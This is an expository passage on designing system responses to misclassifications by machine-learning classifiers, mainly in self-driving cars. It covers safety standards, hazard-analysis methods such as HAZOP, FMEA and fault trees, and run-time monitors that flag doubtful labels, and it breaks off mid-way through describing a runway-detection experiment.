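# Designing System Responses to Misclassification by Machine-Learning Classifiers

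## Why a classifier's error is treated as a hazard

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle" for an object in a camera image. Most classifiers are now built with machine learning. Engineers collect examples that people have labelled, instead of writing rules for each class, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. The match is rarely complete, and even a classifier that fits every training example can give the wrong class for a new input. An error in a spam filter does little harm, but one in a car, an aircraft or a factory robot can injure someone, so engineers who build such systems plan for wrong outputs much as they plan for a burst hose or a dead sensor. They list the errors that matter and decide in advance how the rest of the system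 will respond to them.

A misclassification is a single wrong answer, and the error rate is the share of inputs misclassified. Engineers estimate this rate on labelled examples withheld from training. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, pointed out that this estimate carries only a statistical guarantee. Even an exact rate would describe errors over an unlimited number of inputs, but one vehicle encounters a finite number, so its own error rate may be quite different.

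A single rate also combines false negatives, where the classifier misses something that is present, with false positives, where it reports something that is absent. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* illustrates both with the doors of a driverless train. If the door camera's classifier misses a passenger in the doorway, the doors may close on that passenger. If it reports a passenger who isn't there, the train cannot leave. False positives can also be dangerous. ISO (2022), the international standards body, describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, where other traffic may be following closely.

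### A pedestrian labelled as a static object

A self-driving car in city traffic might use a classifier to label each object in its forward camera's image as a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or static object, such as a signpost or bin. Conventional software then plans the car's path. Its rules let the car pass close to static objects without slowing, because they stay where they are, but require a lower speed and more room near pedestrians, who may step off the kerb. On a wet evening, the classifier labels a person in a dark coat, standing motionless beside a signpost, as a static object. The camera works, the planning software runs as written, and the car's internal map shows an object in the right place but with the wrong class.

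*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a similarly designed automatic braking system, in which a learned component detects pedestrians and a controller with fixed logic applies the brakes. A pedestrian's size or clothing, the lighting and the weather can all lead the system to violate its safety requirements. The fixed logic does not prevent this, because even a flawless controller will respond incorrectly when it receives a wrong label.

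A misclassification also gives no sign that it has occurred. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) tested a driving function that relied on a traffic-sign classifier with nothing to check it. When the classifier misread a speed sign, the function kept reporting a fully safe state, even when the car was above the true limit.

### From a wrong label to harm

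Safety engineers distinguish between several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The definitions in the table follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, as given in *ISO 26262 Definitions* by the software vendor Ansys.

| Term | Meaning | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A difference between a computed value and the true one | The label reads "static object" and the object is a person |
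| Failure | Loss of the ability to perform a function as required | The car does not slow down for the person |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The car drives past a pedestrian too fast and too close |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely the pass is to end in a collision, and how bad the injury would be |
| Safe state | An operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk | The car creeps past with a wide margin, or waits clear of traffic |

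The wrong label can be an error or a failure, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. By that definition, the label "static object" is a failure of the classifier, whose service is to supply labels, and an error inside the car. They added that many errors never affect the service a system delivers. If a radar prompts the car to brake despite the label, the car has not failed. If the car does not brake but the pedestrian stays on the kerb, there is a hazard but no harm. A designer can place a safeguard at any of these steps, most of which lie outside the classifier.

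Three standards divide up the ground:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic and programmable systems carry out, and it fixes how dependable each function must be from the risk that the function has to reduce, as IEC (2022), the body that publishes it, explains.
- ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions.
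- ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any such fault, from a "functional insufficiency": a gap in the specification, or a limit on what the technology can do.

The mislabelled pedestrian belongs mainly under ISO 21448, which mentions misclassification by an algorithm as one such limit. The border is partly a convention. ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, meaning faults that people build in during development, but treats them separately because they need their own measures. Newer documents deal with machine learning more directly. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both road-vehicle standards for components built with AI. The draft of the next IEC 61508 at the British standards body BSI covers some AI software, and The 61508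 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for that edition. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares the existing standards and concludes that they do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks, the kind of model behind most camera classifiers.

### Why engineers cannot simply fix the defect

When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer compares its behaviour with the specification, then finds and corrects the lines that cause the difference. Avižienis and colleagues call this fault removal. It requires a specification and identifiable faulty lines, and a trained classifier has neither in the usual form.

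Salay and colleagues suggested, following earlier work, that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people grasp such categories partly through examples and only partly through rules. A partial rule, such as a maximum height of nine feet, can eliminate some false positives, but it cannot distinguish a person in a dark coat from a post. In practice the training examples stand in for the specification, and they cannot cover every possible scene, so a classifier may label a pedestrian a static object even though no line of code is faulty.

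Engineers can still add pictures of motionless people in dark coats and retrain the model. This often helps, and nobody in the field opposes it, but the process has no end point. Retraining can also produce a very different internal structure, sometimes even from the same data, which makes a model hard to debug and earlier safety assessments hard to reuse, as Salay and colleagues warned. Fixing errors on people in dark coats may change how the model classifies cyclists, so someone has to check those results too.

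Some errors will remain whatever engineers do. In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee traced them to two sources, the image and the learning process. An image can be ambiguous when an object is far away or in darkness, rain, fog or smoke. Learning can go wrong because training data contain gaps and labeling mistakes, and because learning methods do better on common cases than on rare ones. These methods can also rely on coincidences. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs turned out to be using snow in the background. Conditions after deployment may also differ from those in the training data. The committee concluded that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that system design has to take this into account.

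Classifiers' error rates are several orders of magnitude higher than the failure rates achievable in safety-critical software. The National Academies committee noted that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, whereas current methods for safety-critical software allow critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of photographs and the second is a rate for a whole subsystem, for which the committee gave no unit. Still, even a classifier a hundred times better than the benchmark figure would leave most of the gap, and the committee thought it essentially impossible to close the gap through statistical learning alone.

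Taking many pictures of the same pedestrian does not reliably correct a classifier's error, because errors on similar pictures are not independent. A trained classifier usually gives the same answer to the same input, and its mistakes cluster around particular features of the input, as *Planning for Mistakes* explains. Seven frames of a motionless person in a dark coat are nearly identical, so if the classifier mislabels one, it will probably mislabel the rest. If each frame instead had an independent 5 percent chance of a wrong label, the chance of seven wrong labels in a row would be 0.05⁷, about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below one in a billion.

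Accuracy still matters, and the National Academies committee also called for redesigned components that hold a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions in which the system has to work. But it described choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. Salay and colleagues had argued similarly in 2017 that where the potential harm is greatest, more training data alone is unlikely to bring the error rate low enough, so the standard should require fault tolerance, meaning a design that avoids failures while faults are present.

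The committee found that a system making decisions on the road has to hedge against uncertainty or reduce it. Its example is an object 100 metres ahead that the vision system cannot identify. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, because a nearer view may identify the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is of an unfamiliar type and looks capable of moving, the vehicle should leave a very large margin. With the person by the signpost, this policy delays the car by a few seconds when the object really is a post. The policy works only if the car detects that the label is doubtful, which it may fail to do because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

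### Three senses of "known to be wrong"

When engineers say a classifier is known to be wrong, they may mean different things, and the right response depends on which they mean.

The makers of a self-driving car know before it leaves the factory that its classifier will mislabel some pedestrians, but they don't know which ones or when. They therefore need to decide at the design stage whether to fit a second sensor, how fast the car may drive past people, what it should do when it is unsure what an object is, and how many errors the whole design can tolerate. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating the model as an unreliable component and assuming that any single prediction may be wrong. However, the car cannot use an error rate alone to decide what to do at a given moment. If it braked for every signpost because some might be people, it would be useless as transport.

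While a car is driving, evidence can emerge that a particular classifier output is wrong. The label may flip between "static object" and "pedestrian" from frame to frame, or the radar may detect movement where the classifier reports a post. This evidence doesn't prove an error, because the system has no access to the true state of the world while it runs, a difficulty that *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) takes as a starting point. The car has to respond automatically and quickly. It can set the label aside, slow down or rely on another sensor, but its response must still be acceptable if the label was right. Retraining is too slow to help in this situation.

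Months later, incident reports may show that cars of this model regularly mislabel people who stand still beside signposts. The makers then know of a class of errors that affects every car with the same software. An average can hide such a class for a long time. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of an obstacle detector with 99.99 percent accuracy that could still consistently miss wheelchair users. Once the makers know the pattern, they should no longer count it as part of the expected error rate. They have to restrict where the cars drive, repair the software, and check the repair before they lift the restriction.

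Robotaxi companies issued several recalls in 2026 over possible recognition errors. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June after some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) that the software could not recognise such zones and closures. In *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, Campbell (2026) reported that Zoox issued a recall in July because smoke could confuse its vehicles. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November over entries into closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers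 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries and noted that Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways because it had no final fix. The reports do not establish that a classifier was to blame, and the fault may lie partly in the planning software. Either way, restricting where the cars drive protects people while engineers look for the cause.

Functional safety provides a method for listing the dangerous errors that engineers can foresee, and for specifying and testing a response to each. Resilience engineering studies how a system and the people who run it keep working when something unforeseen happens.

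## From a possible error to a specified response

Engineers can start their list of errors with a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a classifier gave each label to objects of each true class. The classifier in the pedestrian example has four classes, so its matrix has sixteen cells, four for correct labels and twelve for errors, such as pedestrians labelled as static objects. The matrix shows how common each error was in testing, but not how much harm it would do. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with traffic lights. Labelling a red light green is a safety problem, while labelling a green light red only makes the vehicle perform worse.

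### Turning a matrix cell into a requirement

To write a requirement for one cell, an engineer first describes a situation in which the error could occur, because the same wrong label may be dangerous on one street and irrelevant on another. The engineer then uses the planning software's rules to work out what the car would do and who could be hurt. The next steps are to rate the severity of the harm, specify a response and set a deadline. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the four severity classes in ISO 26262 as no injuries (S0), light to moderate injuries (S1), severe injuries that people will probably survive (S2) and injuries that they may not survive (S3). The table works through three errors using illustrative speeds, distances and ratings.

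| Error | Situation | Consequence | Severity | Required response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian labelled static object | Person standing beside a signpost; car approaching at 50 km/h | Car passes close by without slowing and may hit the person | S3 | If other evidence contradicts the label, slow to 20 km/h and leave more room | Start braking within 1.4 s of the point 40 m away |
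| Static object labelled pedestrian | Signpost on an empty pavement; another car close behind | Car brakes for nobody and the car behind may hit it | S1 | Slow down, but no harder than 2.5 m/s² until another sensor confirms a person | Applies from the first brake command |
| Cyclist labelled pedestrian | Cyclist standing at the kerb | None, because the planner treats both alike here | S0 | None; record the reason | None |

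The 1.4 seconds come from the braking distance. Slowing from 50 to 20 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 20 metres. If the camera first sees the person from 40 metres away, that leaves 20 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to detect the doubtful label and start braking. Under the second row's braking limit of 2.5 m/s², the car needs about 32 metres to slow down, which leaves just over half a second. Both requirements apply when the label switches between "pedestrian" and "static object", because it could be either error. The designer might then have the car enter such streets at 40 km/h, which gives it about 1.9 seconds even with the gentler braking.

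Mistaking a standing cyclist for a pedestrian needs no response because this planner keeps the same speed and distance for both. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe a similar case, in which a neural network mistakes an unfamiliar road sign that requires stopping for another that also does. The engineer should still record why the error is harmless, because that reason could stop applying, for example if a later version of the planner allowed a smaller gap for cyclists. A moving cyclist labelled as a pedestrian needs a separate entry because the planner would predict walking pace.

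The choice of standard can determine whether an error gets a response. ISO 26262 assigns an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) based on severity, exposure, meaning how likely the situation is (E1 to E4), and controllability, meaning how easily people can avoid the harm (C0 to C3, where C3 is hardest). In the standard's table, the level in effect depends on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the strictest level, ASIL D, and a total of 7 gives the lowest, ASIL A. Combinations below 7 are rated QM, for quality management, and carry no ASIL requirement.

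Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm applied this to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module classifies whether the car is inside its operational design domain. On an ordinary road close to a motorway, the module might wrongly classify the car as inside the domain, the driver might accept the offer to let go of the wheel, and the car might leave its lane. They rated this S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so under ISO 26262 the error is QM and needs no safe state. Under ISO 21448, however, it needs further assessment because severity and controllability are both above zero. Assuming this assessment would find too much risk, they derived extra requirements. One requires the module to compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds,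 which means alerting the driver and slowing down in a controlled way.

This requirement is specific enough to test, although Abbaspour and colleagues offer the numbers only as a proof of concept. The deadline covers only the request, not the slowing down that follows. With five scores a second, a drop in confidence can also go undetected for up to 200 milliseconds. The request may therefore come 300 milliseconds after the drop, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels about nine metres. The requirement also misses a more serious case, in which the module is wrong but its confidence score never falls below 0.80. Other requirements on their list, such as checking the position against GPS, camera and radar together, partly cover this case.

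### Methods for finding the errors

A confusion matrix contains only errors that consist of swapping one class for another. To find other kinds, engineers use methods that are older than machine learning. One is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe the procedure. A team of experts divides the system into parts called nodes and combines each node's attributes with a set of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "late". Every combination suggests a possible deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and remedies. For the label that passes from the classifier to the planner, the guide words might suggest these deviations:

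- **No:** the classifier reports nothing where a person is standing.
- **Other than:** it reports a static object.
- **Part of:** it reports one person where there are two.
- **As well as:** it reports a person and also that person's reflection in a shop window.
- **Late:** it gives the right label after the car has passed the last point at which it could brake.

Only the second of these appears in the four-class matrix. The late label would count as correct in an accuracy test, but the person is in as much danger as if the label had been wrong.

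Qi and colleagues apply HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the model's internal layers. They argue that the analysis must go below the system level because some remedies for misclassification depend on how engineers trained and built the model. For these lower levels, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* adds the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for deliberate attacks) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). For "wrong label", for example, one cause is human error in labelling and one remedy is to check the labels. Such remedies make errors rarer. The system's responses to errors that have already happened come mostly from the top level, where the remedies include keeping a greater distance when the classifier is uncertain.

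The method depends heavily on the people who use it. Qi and colleagues concede that the choice of guide words is subjective. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), no systematic method exists for adapting the words to a new field, and the number of combinations can become unmanageable. Even ten nodes with five attributes each and eight guide words give a team 400 deviations to discuss.

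Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a component. The team lists each way the component can fail and traces the effects on the system. For a classifier, the failure modes can be the twelve error cells, together with missing, extra and late outputs. Teams often rate each one for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. A team that relies on this number alone may address a less severe failure first. On scales from 1 to 10, a missed pedestrian rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection scores 160, while needless braking rated 4, 7 and 6 scores 168.

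The ML FMEA, a 2025 method, applies this analysis to the development process rather than to the classifier's outputs. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field, and lists possible failures and known remedies for each. For example, the training data will be incomplete if nobody requests pictures of people in dark coats. The remedies include defining the problem more clearly and consulting people who know the field. Slow data collection can leave a model with pictures from the wrong season. A few of the remedies are for errors after release, such as the ability to return to an earlier software version. The method helps explain why a classifier mislabels people, but a team that completes all eleven steps still has to decide what the car does when that happens. Schmitt and colleagues,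 most of whom work at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, say a worked example showing the method's benefits is still to come.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works downwards. In the pedestrian example, the top event is "car passes a person too fast and too close". Below it, an AND gate joins the conditions that must all hold: the classifier gives the wrong label, no other sensor prompts the car to slow down, and the car is not already driving slowly. An OR gate joins alternatives, such as darkness, rain or an unusual posture as causes of the wrong label. Engineers can add a safeguard at any branch under the AND gate, because preventing any one condition prevents the top event. They can also calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities below it, as long as they account for common causes, such as heavy rain that might affect both the camera and a second sensor.

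### Tracing an error to a hazard under water

Dong and colleagues combined HAZOP and fault trees to analyse a small underwater robot that inspects assets such as pipelines and wind-farm cables. They ran the robot in a simulated water tank containing six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the robot's docking cage. A neural network located and labelled the objects. The analysis began with the mission's requirements: the robot must find every asset, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from the assets and dock safely.

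In the HAZOP, they examined the data flowing from the object detector to the obstacle-avoidance and path-planning software. Using the guide word "wrong value", they identified misclassification as a cause. They listed erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, collision and a failed inspection as consequences. For mitigation, they proposed acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance whenever the robot is uncertain.

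Dong and colleagues wrote out single paths as chains of events, because a table like this does not convert directly into a fault tree when one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. One chain starts with a misclassified asset and passes through three intermediate events before the robot loses its safe distance. This chain forms one path in a fault tree with that loss as the top event. Engineers can start from a tolerable probability for the top event and work back to an acceptable error rate for the classifier. If a mitigation adds a new safety property, the team repeats the HAZOP with that property included.

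The study shows that established methods can connect a wrong label to a specific hazard and to possible responses. Its experiments measured the classifier's reliability but did not test whether the three mitigations keep the robot at a safe distance. The mitigations also lack details an engineer would need to build them. For example, "Maximum safe distance maintained if uncertain" is a testable requirement only if it specifies an uncertainty threshold, a distance in metres and a deadline.

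The wording of the distance property also has a gap. It applies once the robot has "detected and recognised" an asset, so, read literally, a robot that never recognises the asset cannot violate it. The fault tree includes this case as a violation anyway, which is clearly the intention. The same mistake is easy to make with cars. If a rule requires the car to slow down for every object labelled "pedestrian", a car that drives quickly past a mislabelled person still satisfies it, so the requirement has to refer to people, not labels.

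### Correct labels that lead to harm

The four cells of the matrix that hold correct labels also need analysis. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a learned component's output can put a system into a hazardous state. It distinguishes accurate outputs from outputs with error, and expected performance, which resembles what developers saw during validation, from unexpected performance. The paper gives an example of each of the four resulting modes.

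| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected performance** | A car correctly locates lane markings that a road crew has removed, and follows them | A car estimates that the edge of its lane is farther away than it is, and drifts out |
| **Unexpected performance** | A drone turns left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, where the rules of the air require both to turn right | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

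Traces of the old lane markings may stay visible after roadworks. If the training data contained no such markings, the component may find them and measure their distance correctly while the car moves into the neighbouring lane. If the classifier's only classes are "marking" and "no marking", then "marking" is the correct label for these traces, though it would be wrong if there were also a "removed marking" class. Whether an output counts as an error therefore depends on which classes the designers chose. In the pedestrian example, a wheeled bin is correctly labelled a static object until the wind pushes it into the road.

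This limits what better monitoring of the classifier can achieve. A run-time monitor that looks for doubtful labels isn't designed to flag a correct one, so the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as comparing a car's planned path with a map or with the movement of other traffic. Smith and colleagues think developers will manage the two expected modes largely through prevention, such as adding known hazardous conditions to the training data. For the unexpected modes they rely more on detection while the system runs, on recovery, and on safeguards in the system's architecture. These include disengaging a hazardous output and comparing the component with a differently built one that does the same job. They support the scheme with examples and reasoning rather than a trial on a real system, and they present it as a guide to thinking about hazards, not a complete list.

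### What standards and guidance require

The most direct requirements for a response come from version 1 of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York. Developers following the guidance have to predict the wrong outputs that a model may give and record them in an "erroneous behaviour log". They then have to provide evidence that the system's monitoring will identify any logged behaviour that could violate a safety requirement (claim G6.8), and that the system can respond acceptably when the monitoring reveals such behaviour (claim G6.9).

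Hawkins and colleagues mention redundancy and safe degraded operation as possible responses, but leave the choice to the designer and set no deadline. Their examples are more specific. In one, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight returns control to a human driver when the light falls below a defined level. In another, if the car loses a pedestrian it has already identified for a few frames, it continues to treat the person as present, because people do not suddenly vanish. In a third, the car uses the majority classification over a series of frames to compensate for errors in single frames. Majority voting would do little for the motionless person in the dark coat, whom the classifier is likely to mislabel in nearly every frame.

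ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs of AI components. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, analyse its possible errors and their causes, and define measures to prevent or mitigate them. After release, the maker needs mechanisms for responding to unacceptable risks and has to approve any modified AI system again before it returns to operation. For the error analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend methods including HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees.

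ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and similar targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this breakdown is missing for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* notes that developers may also have to adjust the AI system's requirements during development or operation, which affects the safety concept of the surrounding system. For example, if a classifier cannot reach its target for pedestrians, the designers may have to lower the car's speed or add a sensor.

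ISO moved the document to the stage "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, and the 2024 edition stays available in the meantime. A separate proposal, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, would have contained general requirements, but in March 2026 ISO gave it the stage code it uses for abandoned proposals. Work on a planned technical report with practical examples, listed as DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026.

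Outside the car industry, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that informs developers but does not set requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report covers several architectures that a designer can choose from for responding to errors: mechanisms that detect a problem and switch over, a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, and redundancy with diverse components.

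A three-part series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to succeed the report. The first part sets requirements, according to its title on the AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* page. The second part gives guidance, and its scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026.

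None of these documents prescribes how a particular system should respond to a particular misclassification. A general standard could hardly do that, because stopping is often a good response for a factory robot but impossible for an aircraft in flight. The drawback is that two carmakers can follow the same document and choose different responses and deadlines for the same error, so an assessor has to judge whether each choice is acceptable.

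### Whether such a list can ever be complete

All these methods depend on people anticipating what could go wrong, but an open street produces situations that nobody has anticipated. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch explain that more effort cannot solve this. Engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, signs and road users, but a camera also responds to light, weather, colours and textures, and at the level of pixels the number of combinations is practically infinite. ISO 21448 therefore requires carmakers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring their cars in use. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to look for gaps, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, though neither monitoring nor generated cases can reveal every scenario.

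A better approach starts with the consequences of an error as well as its causes. A car can mislabel a person for countless reasons, but it can do only a few dangerous things as a result, such as passing too fast, passing too close or braking without cause. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, works this way. Engineers examine each command a controller can give and identify the conditions that would make it unsafe. For example, braking is unsafe if it comes too late for a person in the road, or if it comes suddenly on a clear road with another car close behind. Engineers can then limit the command itself. A rule that the car must slowly pass any upright, human-sized object near a school protects both the person in the dark coat and someone in a carnival costume whom no analyst had in mind.

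Such a rule makes the car slow down for many signposts, so designers can use it only in some places. They also still need to analyze causes. Abrecht and colleagues point out that very different conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. For example, someone may have put a sticker on a stop sign to confuse the network, or the training data may lack a type of sign. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore recommend working both from hazards down to causes and from component weaknesses up to effects.

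The list of consequences can also have gaps, because analysts have to recognise an action as dangerous before they can limit it. They could miss the danger of the drone's left turn, for example, because it looks like a sensible way to avoid a collision unless they consider what the other pilot will do. A rule that always applies, such as the speed limit near the school, works even if the wrong label goes unnoticed. But a response that needs a trigger, such as "slow down if the label is doubtful", fails if the unforeseen condition that causes the classifier's error also makes the monitor miss it.

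## How a system notices that the classifier is probably wrong

A car on the road cannot check its classifier's labels against the true classes of the objects around it. A run-time monitor therefore looks for signs that tend to accompany errors, and flags a label as suspect when it finds them.

Most of the labels that a good monitor flags can still be correct, because classifier errors are rare. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 object in 100, and a monitor flags 90 percent of the wrong labels and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 labels, the monitor flags 90 wrong ones and misses 10. It also flags 495 correct ones, so about 85 percent of its flags are false alarms.

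Monitors for ordinary software use rules to detect crashes and hardware faults. A wrong label doesn't trigger these rules, so the monitor needs some other sign that the label may be wrong. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) treats predicting a model's errors as a different kind of task from detecting software and hardware faults.

### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups monitors by the threat they address. Its example is a landing aid that finds the runway in an aircraft's camera image.

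A domain monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, usually by comparing readings from other sensors with a list of permitted ranges. The landing aid must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. Engineers can read and verify such rules. But the monitor misses every error that occurs in permitted conditions, and every departure from the domain that no sensor measures. The landing aid's domain also excludes rain and fog, but the monitor could not check for them because the test data had no weather records. A monitor could use machine learning to check camera images for fog, but the National Academies committee warned that domain monitors built on machine learning make errors of their own.

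A novelty monitor compares each input with the training data. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the number of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). They set limits near the extremes of each property, and their monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its limits. The monitor misses classifier errors on ordinary-looking images, and it can also miss strange content, such as a fallen tree on a sunny street, when the image's statistics are ordinary.

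A model-error monitor examines the network's internal values or its output. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the network's last layer whenever it found a runway correctly in training. They grouped these records and defined a "box" for each group, which is a permitted range for every value. In operation, the monitor flags a result whose values lie outside all the boxes. It misses an error if the internal values look like those of a correct answer. This may happen if, for example, the network represents a dark coat much as it represents a post.

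### Signals from the classifier itself

The easiest sign of an error to obtain is low confidence, meaning the classifier gives a low probability to its chosen class. Researchers often grade such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared several signals of error on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Confidence scored 0.92. The distance between an image's internal features and the typical features of its predicted class scored 0.82, and adding this distance to the confidence signals lowered the combined score to 0.88. The study used one network, one dataset and a deliberately simple distance measure, and it tested only images without added fog, noise or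 other changes. The result is a reason to test an elaborate signal against plain confidence before adopting it.

A system can also alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes, including a small rotation and a little blur. On unaltered test images, the resulting consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors in every family of models, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation on one group of networks.

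Their explanation is mathematical. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let γ be the gap between the top two scores, and Δ the list of changes in the scores when the image changes. The label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the change. If "static object" scores 6 and "pedestrian" scores 2, the two scores have to move towards each other by a total of 4 before the label flips. A flip therefore mostly reveals that the gap was small, which the original output already showed. The size of the change could add something, but among images with similar gaps it predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

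Stability did help where confidence was misleading. It beat the score gap on images with added noise, but it lost this advantage on kinds of change that were not in the data used to fit the detector. It also reached an AUROC of 0.83 in separating normal images from ones altered to deceive the network, compared with 0.37 for confidence. But Kalita and Singh found many predictions that were stable and wrong on a set of retinal scans.

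A monitor can also look for particular features inside the network. The European aviation regulator, EASA, recommends monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. To monitor the last of these, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, split the internal values of a runway-locating network into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns respond to runway edges and markings, and others to haze or image style. A monitor that checked for about 34 of them could tell images containing a runway from images cropped to exclude it, with an AUROC of 0.96. They did not test whether the monitor notices when the network puts a visible runway in the wrong place. On a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated aircraft position by hundreds of metres.

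### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Each test image contained one runway, which the network had to draw a box around. The box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the total area the two boxes covered. The network failed to meet this strict standard on 20.2 percent of the images.

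They measured three shares of all test images. The safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. The availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected. The last column of the table is the residual hazard divided by the share of images the monitor accepted.

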